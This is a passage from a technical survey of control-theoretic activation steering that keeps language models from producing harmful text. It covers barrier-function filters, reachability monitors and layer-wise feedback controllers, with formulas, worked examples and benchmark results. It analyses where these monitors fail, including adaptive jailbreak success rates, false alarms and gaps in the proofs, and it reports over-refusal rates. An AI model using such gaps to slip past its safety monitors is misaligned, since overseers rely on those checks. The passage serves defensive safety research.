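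Each barrier b_k is a five-layer neural network that turns a hidden state into one number. By default there are four barriers, which together have slightly fewer parameters than SaP on Qwen2-1.5B. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = Σ_safe Σ_k max(0, −b_k(h)) + λ Σ_unsafe max(0, min_k b_k(h) + ε)

The first part of the loss is zero when every barrier is zero or positive at every safe state. The second is zero when each unsafe state has at least one barrier at −ε or lower. The constant λ weights errors on unsafe states. The loss doesn't depend on how the state moves, so training produces classifiers, and the barrier condition is applied only at run time.

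### From a quadratic program to one formula

The barrier condition needs a model of how the state moves. Tran and colleagues don't learn one. They assume that the filter sets the rate of change directly:

h' = u

In the general form f(h) + g(h)u, this means no drift and an input that acts separately on every entry. The model's own move from the previous token's hidden state to the current one, u₀ = h_t − h_(t−1), takes the place of the robot planner's proposed input. If any barrier is negative at h_t, the filter solves

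minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇b_k(h_t)·u ≥ −α b_k(h_t) for every k

and replaces h_t with h_(t−1) + u. If all the barriers are zero or positive, it leaves h_t alone. Unlike the robot's filter, it therefore doesn't slow a state that is approaching the boundary from inside.

With these dynamics, almost any smooth classifier would qualify as a barrier function. The control u is unlimited and can push the hidden state in any direction, so some u satisfies the barrier condition wherever the classifier's gradient is not zero.

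To avoid running a solver, the default version merges the barriers into one with the log-sum-exp formula:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ_k e^(−κ b_k(h))

B is a smooth approximation of the smallest barrier value and never exceeds it, so B ≥ 0 guarantees that every b_k is zero or positive. The gap between B and the smallest value is at most (ln K)/κ, where K is the number of barriers. For example, if κ = 1, two barriers with values 1 and 3 give B ≈ 0.87. With four barriers and κ = 100, the setting for the HarmBench experiments, the gap is at most 0.014.

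A single constraint has the same closed-form solution as the robot's filter:

u = u₀ + [max(0, −αB(h_t) − ∇B(h_t)·u₀) / ‖∇B(h_t)‖²] ∇B(h_t)

A second version, called Top-2, uses only the two most violated barriers and has a longer closed-form solution. A third version solves the full quadratic program.

### One correction by hand

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, h = (h₁, h₂), and the only barrier is b(h) = 2 − h₁, so states with h₁ above 2 are unsafe. The previous state was (2.5, 0) and the proposed state is (3, 1), so the proposed move is u₀ = (0.5, 1) and b(3, 1) = −1.

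The gradient of b is (−1, 0), which turns the barrier condition into −u₁ ≥ α, or u₁ ≤ −α. The proposed move has u₁ = 0.5 and fails. The nearest acceptable move changes u₁ to −α and leaves the second entry alone:

| | α = 0.01 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected move u | (−0.01, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Corrected state | (2.49, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| b at the corrected state | −0.49 | 0.5 |
| Verdict | still unsafe | safe |

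Even at the weak setting, the filter removes the whole proposed move of 0.5 towards the unsafe side. The constant α only sets how much more it corrects beyond that.

Tran and colleagues describe violations as "exponentially stabilized" by the filter. In the continuous model this means that the violation, here the distance by which h₁ exceeds 2, shrinks at a rate of at least α times its current size. After t units of time, a violation that starts at 0.5 is at most

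0.5 e^(−αt)

With one unit of time per token and α = 0.01, this bound takes 69 tokens to halve and still allows a violation of 0.07 after 200 tokens. With α = 1, it falls to 0.18 after a single token. Exponential decay can therefore be slow, and the bound never reaches zero. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee that a single step will bring the state into the safe set.

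One remedy is to correct the hidden state in several small steps. *ODESteer* (Zhao et al., 2026) defines its barrier as the logarithm of the ratio between a hidden state's likelihood among desirable examples and its likelihood among undesirable ones. It follows the barrier's gradient, recalculating the direction at each step. Zhao et al. report an improvement of 5.7% on TruthfulQA and smaller gains on two other benchmarks. Tran and colleagues point out that this method uses the barrier to choose a direction but does not constrain the final state.

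### What Theorem 1 proves

Theorem 1 in BarrierSteer concerns the merged barrier B. It assumes that the barriers are continuously differentiable, which holds because the networks use smooth functions. It also assumes that, near the current state, the motion is locally Lipschitz (nearby states move at similar rates) and the straight line between the last two states approximates this motion well.

Under these assumptions, the corrected move satisfies the barrier condition for B. Integrating that condition over one unit of time proves that B after the correction is at least e^(−α) times its value before. If B was positive, it stays positive, so the state remains in the safe set. If B was negative, the violation shrinks to at most e^(−α) times its earlier size.

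The proof also requires the gradient of B to be nonzero wherever B is negative, since otherwise no input can satisfy the condition. This requirement is not among the theorem's stated assumptions.

The theorem's safe set also has no margin. Singh and colleagues object that barrier filters of this kind let a trajectory come arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a small modelling error can push it out of the safe set. BarrierSteer has a threshold that could provide a margin, but Tran and colleagues set it to zero.

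### Jumps between tokens

The theorem describes smooth motion during one correction, but in the algorithm the state jumps from one token to the next. The theorem and the algorithm do not match even in the simplest case, because the proof starts the motion at h_t, where it evaluates the barrier, while the algorithm starts its step at h_(t−1).

With the same barrier and α = 1, but a previous state of (4, 0) and a proposed state of (3, 1), the first entry already changes by −1, exactly as the condition requires. The filter therefore leaves the proposed state unchanged, one unit outside the safe set. According to the theorem, the violation should have shrunk to 0.37 or less.

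The update does better when the previous state was safe. For a single flat barrier, the corrected state satisfies

b(h_(t−1) + u) ≥ b(h_(t−1)) − α b(h_t)

The filter acts only when b(h_t) is negative, so the last term raises the right-hand side. The corrected state is therefore safer than the previous one, no matter how large the jump or how small α is. If the filter uses corrected states as starting points for later tokens, the vectors it passes on stay in the safe set once they enter it. This may be why very small values of α stop most attacks in the experiments.

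This argument fails for BarrierSteer's barriers, however, because they are curved. The gradient at h_t may poorly predict how b changes around h_(t−1), especially after a long jump. The proof needs the barrier condition to hold along the whole path, but the filter enforces it at only one point. An extra check after the correction would catch a failure, and the filter could then correct again, but the published algorithm makes at most one correction per token.

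The equation h' = u has another limitation, which comes from the model's architecture. The next token's layer-20 hidden state depends on earlier tokens only through layers 1 to 20. The filter edits the output of layer 20, so its correction reaches only the layers above, and it can affect the next proposed state only by changing which token the model draws. In the worked example with α = 1, the filter could keep h₁ at or below 2 while every new token still reaches the filter with h₁ = 3, because the text already written is as unsafe as before.

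Theorem 1 therefore does not cover jumps between tokens. To cover them, a theorem would have to bound the barrier's value for every token the model might draw. CBF-LLM gets its simpler guarantee by testing candidate tokens, but this requires many classifier calls. A third approach is to undo text that has gone wrong. *RBCBF* argues that signals from the current token alone give weak guidance for repair under adversarial prompts, and combines control of the token probabilities with a return to an earlier point in the response.

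### Attack success on held-out behaviours

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on four open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The data split is the one from their re-run of SaP, with 80 harmful behaviours held out of training. Static attack success is the average over nine HarmBench attack methods, while Adaptive Attack optimises against the defended model. XSTest measures over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts, and GSM8K tests mathematical reasoning. Each cell gives the result without the filter, then with it:

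| Model | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Over-refusal | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50% → 0.00% | 70% → 53% (±23) | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19% → 0.83% | 74% → 19.6% (±2.6) | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.06% → 1.28% | 72% → 1.6% (±0.9) | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89% → 0.66% | 62% → 24.8% (±1.8) | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

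The static results are strong, much better than SaP's in the same experiments, and do not depend on the filter having seen the same behaviours in training. However, HarmBench's classifier both labelled the training replies and judged the test replies, which weakens the comparison. If the classifier misses some kind of harm, the barriers learn to miss it too, and the test doesn't reveal the error. As with SaP, some of the replies counted as successful defences may be incoherent text.

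The correction seems to matter more than the detection of unsafe states. On Gemma-2-9B, Tran and colleagues used the learned barriers only to trigger fixed steering. Adding a fixed vector left static attack success at 18.17%, and ablating a fixed direction left it at 12.50%. BarrierSteer's correction, whose size and direction depend on the current state, reduced it to zero. The comparison tested only one strength for the fixed vector, so a better-tuned one might have closed some of the gap.

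BarrierSteer is also fast. On Qwen2-1.5B, the merged version takes 2.40 milliseconds for each token it corrects, compared with 33.77 for the full quadratic program and about 191 for SaP. Total generation time on a set of HarmBench prompts rose from 35.3 to 39.4 seconds, compared with 102 seconds for SaP. The merged version also scales well to more barriers, taking 8.84 milliseconds per token with 60 smaller barriers, while the quadratic program takes 275.

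### The price of a stronger correction

Gemma's adaptive result is much weaker than its perfect static result. The adaptive attack still succeeded 53% of the time on average, and its success varied greatly between training runs (standard deviation 23 points). The table shows the best of the seven values of α that Tran and colleagues tried on this model. The other six gave attack success rates between 64% and 73%, so a stronger correction did not help. Directional ablation lowered the rate to 32% but also cut GSM8K accuracy to 49.5%.

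The method needs a different α for different models. The paper's text gives α = 0.01 for the main results, but its detailed tables show that only the Qwen2 figures use that setting, while those for the other three models use α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, adaptive attacks succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, slightly above the undefended rate, and 61% of the time on Ministral. Static attacks on Ministral succeeded 8.57% of the time at that setting, with a standard deviation of almost 15 points, so the static results are less uniform at a single α than the main results suggest.

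On Qwen2, raising α improved the defence against Adaptive Attack but made the model far less useful:

| α | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 23.89% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.20% | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.66% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
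| 1 | 0.00% | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

At α = 1 the model refused 77% of the harmless prompts, which makes its adaptive attack success of 2.7% much less impressive. The effects of stronger steering vary by model. On Ministral, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 increased over-refusal from 21% to 68% and cut GSM8K accuracy from 62.6% to 10.3%. On Gemma, over-refusal stayed at or below 35% for every α in the sweep.

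Qwen2's GSM8K accuracy fell from 24.94% to 12.95% with the filter, which contradicts the paper's general claim that the filter preserves performance on this test. Reducing α does not avoid the drop, which is already present at 0.001. One possible reason is that even a tiny α cancels the whole proposed move towards the unsafe side, and the barriers may wrongly flag steps in ordinary calculations. But accuracy also fell to between 12.4% and 13.1% with activation addition, directional ablation and SaP. Such similar results from different corrections may have a shared cause, such as the way the evaluation ran the steered models. However, accuracy was 22.9% with ReFT-r1, a learned intervention at the same layer.

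### Merging fourteen barriers

Because each barrier is a separate function, a developer could train one for a new kind of harm and add it to the others without retraining them. Tran and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B with WildGuardMix, a dataset that sorts harmful prompts into 14 risk categories. They trained one barrier per category and evaluated them on 1,120 held-out prompts from all 14 categories.

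Without a filter, 22.77% of the replies were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.74% on average, and merging all 14 reduced it to 0.86%. The barrier trained only on copyright prompts reduced the rate across all categories to 5.71%, so the barriers evidently respond to more than their own category. When linear probes replaced the neural networks, the merged rate was 2.89%, which suggests that curved boundaries help.

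In this experiment, however, Tran and colleagues used κ = 0.01, which can put the merged value of 14 barriers 264 below the smallest one. In the earlier example with two barriers at 1 and 3, κ = 0.01 would give B = −67, even though both constraints hold. The algorithm first checks the barriers separately, so it doesn't correct a state that satisfies all of them. But once one barrier is slightly negative, the size of the correction depends on B and can be hundreds of times larger than needed.

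Tran and colleagues explain the choice differently. They say a small κ makes the filter take more categories into account instead of concentrating on the most violated one. Both effects are present, and the harmful rate alone doesn't show how much each contributes. With values of κ from 2 to 50, at which B tracks the smallest barrier more closely, the merged filter allowed between 7.59% and 9.02% harmful replies, more than the average single barrier did. The full quadratic program, which enforces all 14 constraints without the merging formula, allowed only 1.82%, which is better evidence that separately trained barriers can work together.

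The experiment also used α = 1 throughout, the setting at which the HarmBench barriers made the same model refuse 77% of harmless prompts. Tran and colleagues do not report over-refusal rates or general ability for the 14 merged barriers. A test on Gemma suggests that heavy smoothing reduces general ability. With only four barriers and α = 0.2, lowering κ from 100 to 1 cut MMLU accuracy from 71.0% to 44.3%. The model that achieved the 0.86% rate may therefore have lost much of its usefulness.

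## Reachability: predicting unsafe text before it is written

BarrierSteer changes a hidden state only once one of its barriers turns negative, which can be too late. Karnik and Bansal give an example in which a model continues a sentence about a footballer having a meal with friends. A man asks the player whether he is the new signing, and when he says yes, the man says he is sorry to hear it. The player asks why, and the man insults him. Every word before the insult is harmless, so a classifier that judges only the text so far has nothing to flag. But if the model always picks its most probable token, the opening sentence already determines that the insult will follow.

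Similarly, the robot with mass at x = 8 and speed 3 had not yet hit the wall but could no longer stop. A safety value function handles such cases by scoring a state according to what comes after it. Two methods learn such a function from hidden states. RE-Control predicts how good the finished text will be on average, and BRT-Align predicts how bad the text will get at its worst point.

### Climbing an expected reward

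Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, introduced RE-Control to make replies more helpful and less harmful. Their state s combines the key-value cache with the final-layer vector, and the random draw of each token acts as noise. A reward model, which is a network trained on human preferences, gives each finished response a score r. The value function V predicts that score while the response is still incomplete:

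V(s_t) = the average of V(s_(t+1)) over possible next tokens, and V = r at the end

To train it, the researchers sample several responses to each prompt and score them. They then fit a small network so that its prediction at each token matches its own prediction at the next one, and its last prediction matches the reward. During generation, the method starts from a correction u of zero and repeatedly moves it uphill:

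u ← u + η ∇V(s + u)

A small step size η and a limited number of steps keep the correction small. In the experiments, Kong and colleagues edit only the final-layer vector, so the edit changes the choice of the next token but never enters the cache.

The tests of RE-Control used HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people chose the better of two replies. GPT-4 compared Vicuna-7B's replies with the ones people had chosen, and preferred Vicuna-7B's 57.6% of the time without steering, 64.3% with a fixed vector and 75.6% with RE-Control. A method that scores candidate tokens reached 74.6%, but it took 32 hours, while RE-Control took less than one hour. With some settings, more optimisation reduced the coherence and diversity of the text almost to zero, because the search found vectors that the value function rated highly even though they ruined the text.

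In *Pref-CTRL*, Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026) reran RE-Control with its official code and added a loss that separates the values of preferred and rejected replies, along with a term that limits over-optimisation. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna-7B, these additions raised the win rate by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on which of three language models judged the replies. With Hermes3-8B, CAST, a form of conditional steering, did slightly better than Pref-CTRL according to two of the three judges. It is therefore unclear how much a learned value function improves on a well-chosen steering vector with a threshold.

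Expected reward is also a poor measure of safety. If nine in ten continuations from some state earn a reward of 1 and the tenth earns −5, the average is 0.4, and the state looks acceptable. The reward is given only at the end, so a reply that insults the user halfway through and then apologises may still score well.

### The recursion in BRT-Align

Karnik and Bansal's BRT-Align is named after the backward reachable tube. Its state z_t is the layer-20 hidden state of the latest token. They assume greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, so each prompt leads to exactly one response.

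The failure set consists of states at which a classifier rates the text so far as offensive. If c is the classifier's probability that the text is offensive, the target score is

ℓ(z_t) = 0.5 − c(text up to token t)

The score lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and a state with a score of zero or less counts as a failure. The value function then works backward from the last token T:

V(z_T) = ℓ(z_T)

V(z_t) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z_t) + γ min { ℓ(z_t), V(z_(t+1)) }

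With γ = 1, V is simply the lowest score from token t onward. Karnik and Bansal use γ = 0.99, which gives the current score a little extra weight. For a response of four tokens with scores 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.3, the calculation starts at the bottom of the table:

| Token | Probability of offence | Score ℓ | Calculation | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × (−0.289) | −0.282 |
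| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × (−0.295) | −0.289 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × (−0.3) | −0.295 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.3 | last token | −0.3 |

The monitor raises an alarm when V is zero or negative, so it flags the first token, even though the classifier gives the text at that point only a 10% chance of being offensive.

The discount γ limits how far in advance V can predict a failure. If the score stayed at 0.4 and then dropped to −0.3 at the last token, V would turn negative 55 tokens before the failure. With γ = 0.9, it would turn negative only five tokens before.

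This calculation needs future scores, which don't exist while the model is still writing. Karnik and Bansal therefore train a network to estimate V from z_t alone, using completions that each model wrote for prompts from BeaverTails. They also train a simpler version, Sample-BRT-Align, whose target at every token is the final score, ℓ(z_T). The two versions differ when a text becomes unsafe and then recovers. If the scores are 0.4, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, the recursion gives negative values at the first two tokens, while the target for the simpler version is 0.3 at every token, so it raises no alarm.

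### How reliable the alarms are

Karnik and Bansal tested five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters on three sets of prompts. BeaverTails supplied the training data as well as one test set, while the other two, RealToxicity and UltraSafety, were new to the monitor. They give separate results for unsafe and safe completions only for Llama2-7B:

| Monitor | Unsafe completions flagged | Safe completions passed |
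|---|---|---|
| BRT-Align, recursive | 98.48% | 75.02% (±5.77) |
| BRT-Align, final score | 96.01% | 83.95% (±0.91) |
| RE-Control | 0.00% | 100.00% |

SaP, the other baseline, flagged nearly everything. Both versions of BRT-Align do well by comparison. But the recursive version still flags a quarter of the safe completions, which are much more common than offensive ones, so a developer could not simply stop the model at every alarm. About 14% of Llama2's completions on BeaverTails were offensive. At that rate, 1,000 completions would produce about 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones, so only 39% of alarms would be correct. If 2% of completions were offensive, as for Falcon-7B and gpt-oss-20b on the same prompts, the same error rates would make about 7% of alarms correct.

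RE-Control's failure here is weak evidence about the merits of a tube. Under greedy decoding there is only one continuation, so RE-Control's average over continuations equals the final score. The final-score version of BRT-Align learns the same quantity, yet it caught 96% of unsafe completions and RE-Control caught none, so the difference must come from training. The final-score version is trained on the correct label at every token, whereas RE-Control passes the label back through its own predictions, one token at a time. The recursive version of BRT-Align passes information back in a similar way, but Karnik and Bansal started it from the trained weights of the final-score version.

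Comparing the two versions of BRT-Align is a fairer test of the tube. The version with the recursion catches slightly more unsafe completions but raises many more false alarms. Karnik and Bansal suggest that it is more cautious because the minimum carries the worst risk backward. Their scoring may also exaggerate the false alarms, because it counts a completion as unsafe only if the classifier labels the finished text unsafe. If a text turns offensive and then recovers, an alarm is correct by the definition of the tube but counts as false. The recursion also spreads the classifier's mistakes, since a fragment scored too low lowers the target for all the tokens before it.

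### How early they come

Karnik and Bansal report the average position of the first alarm in the response. For the recursive version, it ranges from token 7.4 on Falcon-7B to token 12.3 on gpt-oss-20b, and for the final-score version, from 10.1 to 28.9. They say the recursive version anticipates harmful completions 7 to 10 tokens in advance on average, but the alarm's position doesn't measure how much warning it gives. An alarm at token 8 gives 30 tokens of warning if the offensive words start at token 38, but none if they start at token 8. The alarm does come before the offensive words in the footballer example and a few others, but they don't report the distribution of lead times.

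An early alarm may also depend more on the prompt than on any forecast. One of the paper's examples begins with a patient asking a doctor for advice on stabbing himself. A monitor that had only learned that such prompts often lead to unsafe text would flag the first token and appear to have predicted what followed. Karnik and Bansal do not compare their monitor with one that reads only the prompt. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, by Fomin, David and LeVi, tests whether a signal inside the model predicts a harmful action or merely describes the prompt and the text so far. It reports negative results for all three monitoring methods it examines, using three families of models.

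The problem is worst for predictors that act very early. *ForeSight* (2026) describes one that predicts whether the whole response will be harmful as soon as the model has generated the first token, using hidden states from several layers. At that point, the predictor has little information beyond the prompt.

*AERIC* (2026) presents a monitor whose training addresses both difficulties. Its data mark the token o at which harmful text begins, so the lead time has a definite meaning. At token t, the label is positive if the harm starts within the next H tokens:

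0 ≤ o − t ≤ H

A linear probe learns to predict this label from the hidden state. A second probe learns to recognise supportive or cautious replies, and a high score from it makes an alarm less likely. A third learns to distinguish safe from unsafe replies to the same prompt, so it can't succeed by recognising the prompt. The monitor combines the three scores and smooths them over successive tokens.

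With a threshold that allowed alarms on at most 10% of safe calibration texts, the monitor raised an alarm within 64 tokens for 64% of harmful requests from HarmBench on Qwen3-8B and 47% on a Gemma model. These are rates of alarms on harmful requests, not of correct predictions of harmful answers, so they are hard to compare with the results for BRT-Align. Still, early detection appears to become much harder under a stricter limit on false alarms. The monitor added 2.3% to generation time, compared with 79% for a separate safety model that checks the text as it is generated.

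### A filter that samples perturbations

BRT-Align can also steer. If V(z_t) is above a threshold τ, its filter does nothing. Otherwise it samples random vectors ε of length at most R and adds the one that gives the highest value:

u = the sampled ε with the highest V(z_t + ε)

This only requires evaluating a small network, without computing gradients. On Llama2-7B, a response took 0.91 seconds on average, compared with 5.76 for RE-Control and 1.75 for SaP.

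Karnik and Bansal measured how often the filter made a response inoffensive, using only prompts that had produced an offensive response without it. The last column comes from a separate experiment that covered all prompts with a single training run. It gives the share of offensive completions without the filter and then with it.

| Model | RE-Control | BRT-Align, final score | BRT-Align, recursive | Offensive share, all prompts (recursive) |
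|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 33.4% | 84.7% | 84.8% | 8.0% → 3.2% |
| Llama2-7B | 48.4% | 70.6% | 73.1% | 9.9% → 4.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 38.0% | 66.5% | 69.4% | 7.5% → 3.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 16.9% | 28.6% | 54.0% | 3.9% → 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.4% | 61.0% | 67.4% | 1.9% → 1.7% |

The recursive version corrects between 54% and 85% of the offensive responses, but the offensive share in the last column falls by less than those rates imply. If the filter corrected 67% of gpt-oss-20b's offensive responses and changed nothing else, the share would fall from 1.9% to about 0.6%, but it fell only to 1.7%. The other four models show the same kind of gap. One explanation is that the filter also makes some harmless responses offensive, which a test restricted to offensive responses cannot detect.

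The baselines on gpt-oss-20b show a similar discrepancy. SaP and RE-Control each made about 40% of the offensive responses inoffensive, but the overall offensive share with either method was 2.0%, no lower than without steering. Some of the apparent success on the selected prompts may therefore reflect responses changing in both directions, with some inoffensive responses becoming offensive. Different averaging across datasets or variation between training runs could also explain part of the gap. The results for all prompts are still the better guide to what a user would see.

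### How large the push is

The filter can change latent states more than its description as one that "minimally perturbs latent states" suggests, because it doesn't select the shortest correction that makes the state safe. If a correction of length 1 gives V = 0.1 and one of length 100 gives V = 0.2, the filter applies the longer one because its V is higher.

If the filter samples candidate pushes uniformly from a ball of radius R, nearly all of them have length close to R, because the hidden states have so many dimensions. Qwen2-1.5B's hidden states have 1,536 entries, and in a ball of that dimension only about two points in ten million lie more than 1% of the radius below the surface. Karnik and Bansal chose R = 100 for this model, although the longest hidden state they recorded had length 80. For Falcon-7B they chose R = 120, and the longest hidden state had length 117.5. For the other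 three models, R was smaller than the longest hidden state, though those maxima may come from a few unusually long states.

Most of such a push is unrelated to safety. A random vector of length 100 in 1,536 dimensions typically has a component of only about 2.6 along any given direction, including the one in which V rises fastest. Keeping the best of many samples improves this somewhat, but the rest of the vector is still noise passed to the later layers.

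This may be why steering made the text less coherent. Karnik and Bansal measure coherence as the cosine similarity between embeddings of the prompt and the response. On prompts that originally led to unsafe text, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.56 across models with the recursive filter, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 with RE-Control. Across all prompts, it changed little. A lower score isn't always bad, since a good reply may move away from an offensive prompt. But in one example, Llama2 originally generated a request for the reader to imagine being a child who had been raped. With the filter, the request was to imagine being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm", which the classifier counts as a success.

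The length of a push is in any case a poor measure of how much it changes the text. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, show this for vectors added just before the model computes its token probabilities. They measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, which for a small push u is approximately

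½ uᵀ F u

The matrix F depends on how the model converts vectors into probabilities. By this measure, a push that raises every token's raw score by the same amount has zero size, however long it is, while a short push that favours one plausible token over another may be large. A filter could use this measure to choose among equally safe corrections. The measure would be harder to compute at layer 20, because the push passes through the remaining layers before the model converts the result into probabilities.

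### Inevitable only within the model

A state belongs to the backward reachable tube only if no control can prevent failure. The standard recursion, which *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) also uses, therefore takes the maximum of V over the available actions at each step. BRT-Align's recursion leaves out this maximum. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge this and call the result an uncontrolled value function, which predicts what happens if nobody intervenes.

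At x = 8 with speed 1, the robot with mass needs only half a unit to stop, so it is well outside the true tube. But it is inside the uncontrolled tube, because without brakes it would hit the wall two seconds later. A monitor for the uncontrolled tube warns that the robot needs to brake, but doesn't show whether braking will still work. Such a monitor on a language model likewise doesn't show the last token at which a correction would succeed.

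The filter compares V(z_t + ε) for different pushes, and each value predicts the outcome of a single push with no further steering. If V were exact, a positive value would mean that one push is enough to keep the response safe. But Karnik and Bansal trained V only on hidden states from unsteered text. Adding a vector longer than any hidden state in the data moves the hidden state far outside that range, where V has to extrapolate. Filters for robots had the same problem when a world model predicted safe outcomes in regions missing from its training data.

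Greedy decoding removes another source of uncertainty. Deployed models usually sample their tokens, so one state can lead to both harmless and offensive text. Karnik and Bansal describe V as a worst-case estimate, but it estimates only the worst moment on one path. Taking the worst of all possible paths would not help, because with sampling almost every state can lead to something offensive. A usable version for sampled text would have to estimate the probability of failure and set a limit on it. RE-Control's average already accounts for sampling, but it averages rewards instead of counting failures.

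V also depends on a single vector instead of the whole cache, so at best it estimates what usually follows similar vectors. It does not account for the changes a correction leaves in the cache.

Karnik and Bansal write that when V is zero or negative, a harmful completion is inevitable. Their own results show that this holds only for an exact V in the idealised model. On Llama2-7B, the learned V was zero or negative for a quarter of the completions that turned out safe without intervention. The filter also assumes that the harmful outcome can still be avoided. The learned function is best understood as a forecast, and developers have to measure its error rates for each model and type of text.

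The forecast has also been tested only narrowly. Karnik and Bansal note that their offensive-language classifier does not cover harms such as misinformation, encouragement of self-harm and jailbreaks. They also did not test the filter against attackers who adapt to it. Nosrati and colleagues say this approach still needs broader definitions of harm, better preservation of meaning and more robustness. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) address the missing controls instead. They train a guardrail with reinforcement learning to predict danger and propose a corrective action. They test it on agents that drive simulated cars or trade online, where refusing to act can itself cause harm.

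## Feedback control from layer to layer

BarrierSteer and BRT-Align both correct the hidden state at a single layer and treat each token as a time step. Other methods treat each layer as a time step and correct the hidden state repeatedly as it passes through the model. The computation from one layer to the next is deterministic, but its equations differ from layer to layer.

### A threshold at every layer

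Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, put a linear probe at each layer they control. (The name stands for Linear Semantic Control.) Each probe estimates the probability that the text has some unwanted property, such as toxicity:

p(h) = σ(w·h)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the user allows a probability of at most p*, the score w·h may be at most m = ln(p*/(1 − p*)). The smallest change that satisfies this limit is

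h_new = h − max(0, w·h − m) w / ‖w‖²

The method applies the same "add just enough" correction as for any flat boundary, at one layer after another. It needs no gradients and takes almost no time. The user can also set a lower limit, which works the same way in the other direction.

In their comparisons with other methods, Cheng and Amo Alonso set p* to 0.005, which gives m ≈ −5.3. The usual threshold for classifying a text as toxic is a probability of 0.5, where the probe's score is zero. With the stricter threshold, the method corrects even a hidden state with a 10% probability of toxicity, which corresponds to a score of about −2.2. This provides the kind of margin that BarrierSteer lacks.

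Cheng and Amo Alonso originally wanted to find the corrections with the smallest total squared length over all layers, taking into account how each layer transforms the corrected state. Solving this would require an optimisation through the whole model for every token, so they dropped the equations linking the layers and solved each layer separately. The resulting corrections still meet every threshold, but they may be larger in total, because the smallest change at one layer can lead to a state that needs more correction at the next.

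### What LiSeCo guarantees

By construction, each correction leaves the probe's score within the chosen limits. In an earlier version, *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso called the method "guaranteed (in-probability)" to steer away from undesired meanings. The current version guarantees only where the hidden states lie and calls control of the model's behaviour an open problem.

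Cheng and Amo Alonso also prove when controlling hidden states would amount to controlling the text. For every possible vector at layer k, the probe's score must equal the score of the model's eventual output. They say that such strong assumptions rarely hold in practice. The condition includes vectors that no text produces, and it does not account for the cache. The researchers also trained each probe on the hidden state at the end of a text, whereas the controller applies it at every new token.

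An experiment on switching from English to Spanish shows that the guarantee can hold even when the model writes in the wrong language. The probes were trained on parallel sentences in the two languages. On text similar to these sentences, a language classifier gave Gemma-2-2B's output an average probability of 0.91 of being Spanish. This fell to 0.61 on proceedings of the European Parliament and 0.29 on computer code, although the corrections satisfied the probes in every case. Gemma often wrote in French or Portuguese instead. A probe trained only on English and Spanish may well accept French because it is not English. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B averaged at least 0.89 on all the new kinds of text.

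Stricter thresholds steadily lowered the share of toxic and negative outputs on all three models, but even the most extreme thresholds did not eliminate them. LiSeCo reduced negativity about as well as Linear-AcT, which learns a linear map from the hidden states of unwanted texts to those of wanted ones, and it kept the text more natural. As in BarrierSteer's tests, the same classifier labelled the training texts and judged the outputs. Cheng and Amo Alonso found that LiSeCo works less well when the prompt already shows the unwanted property, and they recommend it for prevention.

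### Errors from earlier layers

LiSeCo looks only at the current layer. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, use errors from earlier layers as well. They treat the difference r(k) between the average hidden states of wanted and unwanted examples at layer k as an error to remove. A fixed steering vector is then a proportional controller, whose correction is a multiple of the current error. Such controllers usually stop short of the target. For example, a heater whose power is proportional to the temperature gap must settle below the set temperature, because with no gap it would supply no heat to replace what the room loses. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adds two terms:

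u(k) = K_P r(k) + K_I [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_D [r(k) − r(k−1)]

The integral term grows while an error persists, and the derivative term damps the overshoot that this can cause. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the integral term removes the part of a constant disturbance that steering can reach, if the gains are small enough for the loop to be stable. They illustrate this on an untrained model with 150 layers and on Qwen2.5-3B. However, a real model may run out of layers before the error settles.

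In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, PID Steering cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% on Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% on Llama-3-8B. Mean-AcT, which uses only the proportional term but also accounts for corrections at earlier layers, cut it to 0.68% and 1.21%. Nguyen and colleagues call their design closed-loop, but they compute every error in advance from averages over training prompts, so at run time the model receives the same vectors whatever its hidden state is. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a true feedback version, which measures the error at each time step while a model controls a robot. This version caps the correction because stronger interventions made the robot worse at its task.

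### Small steps within one layer

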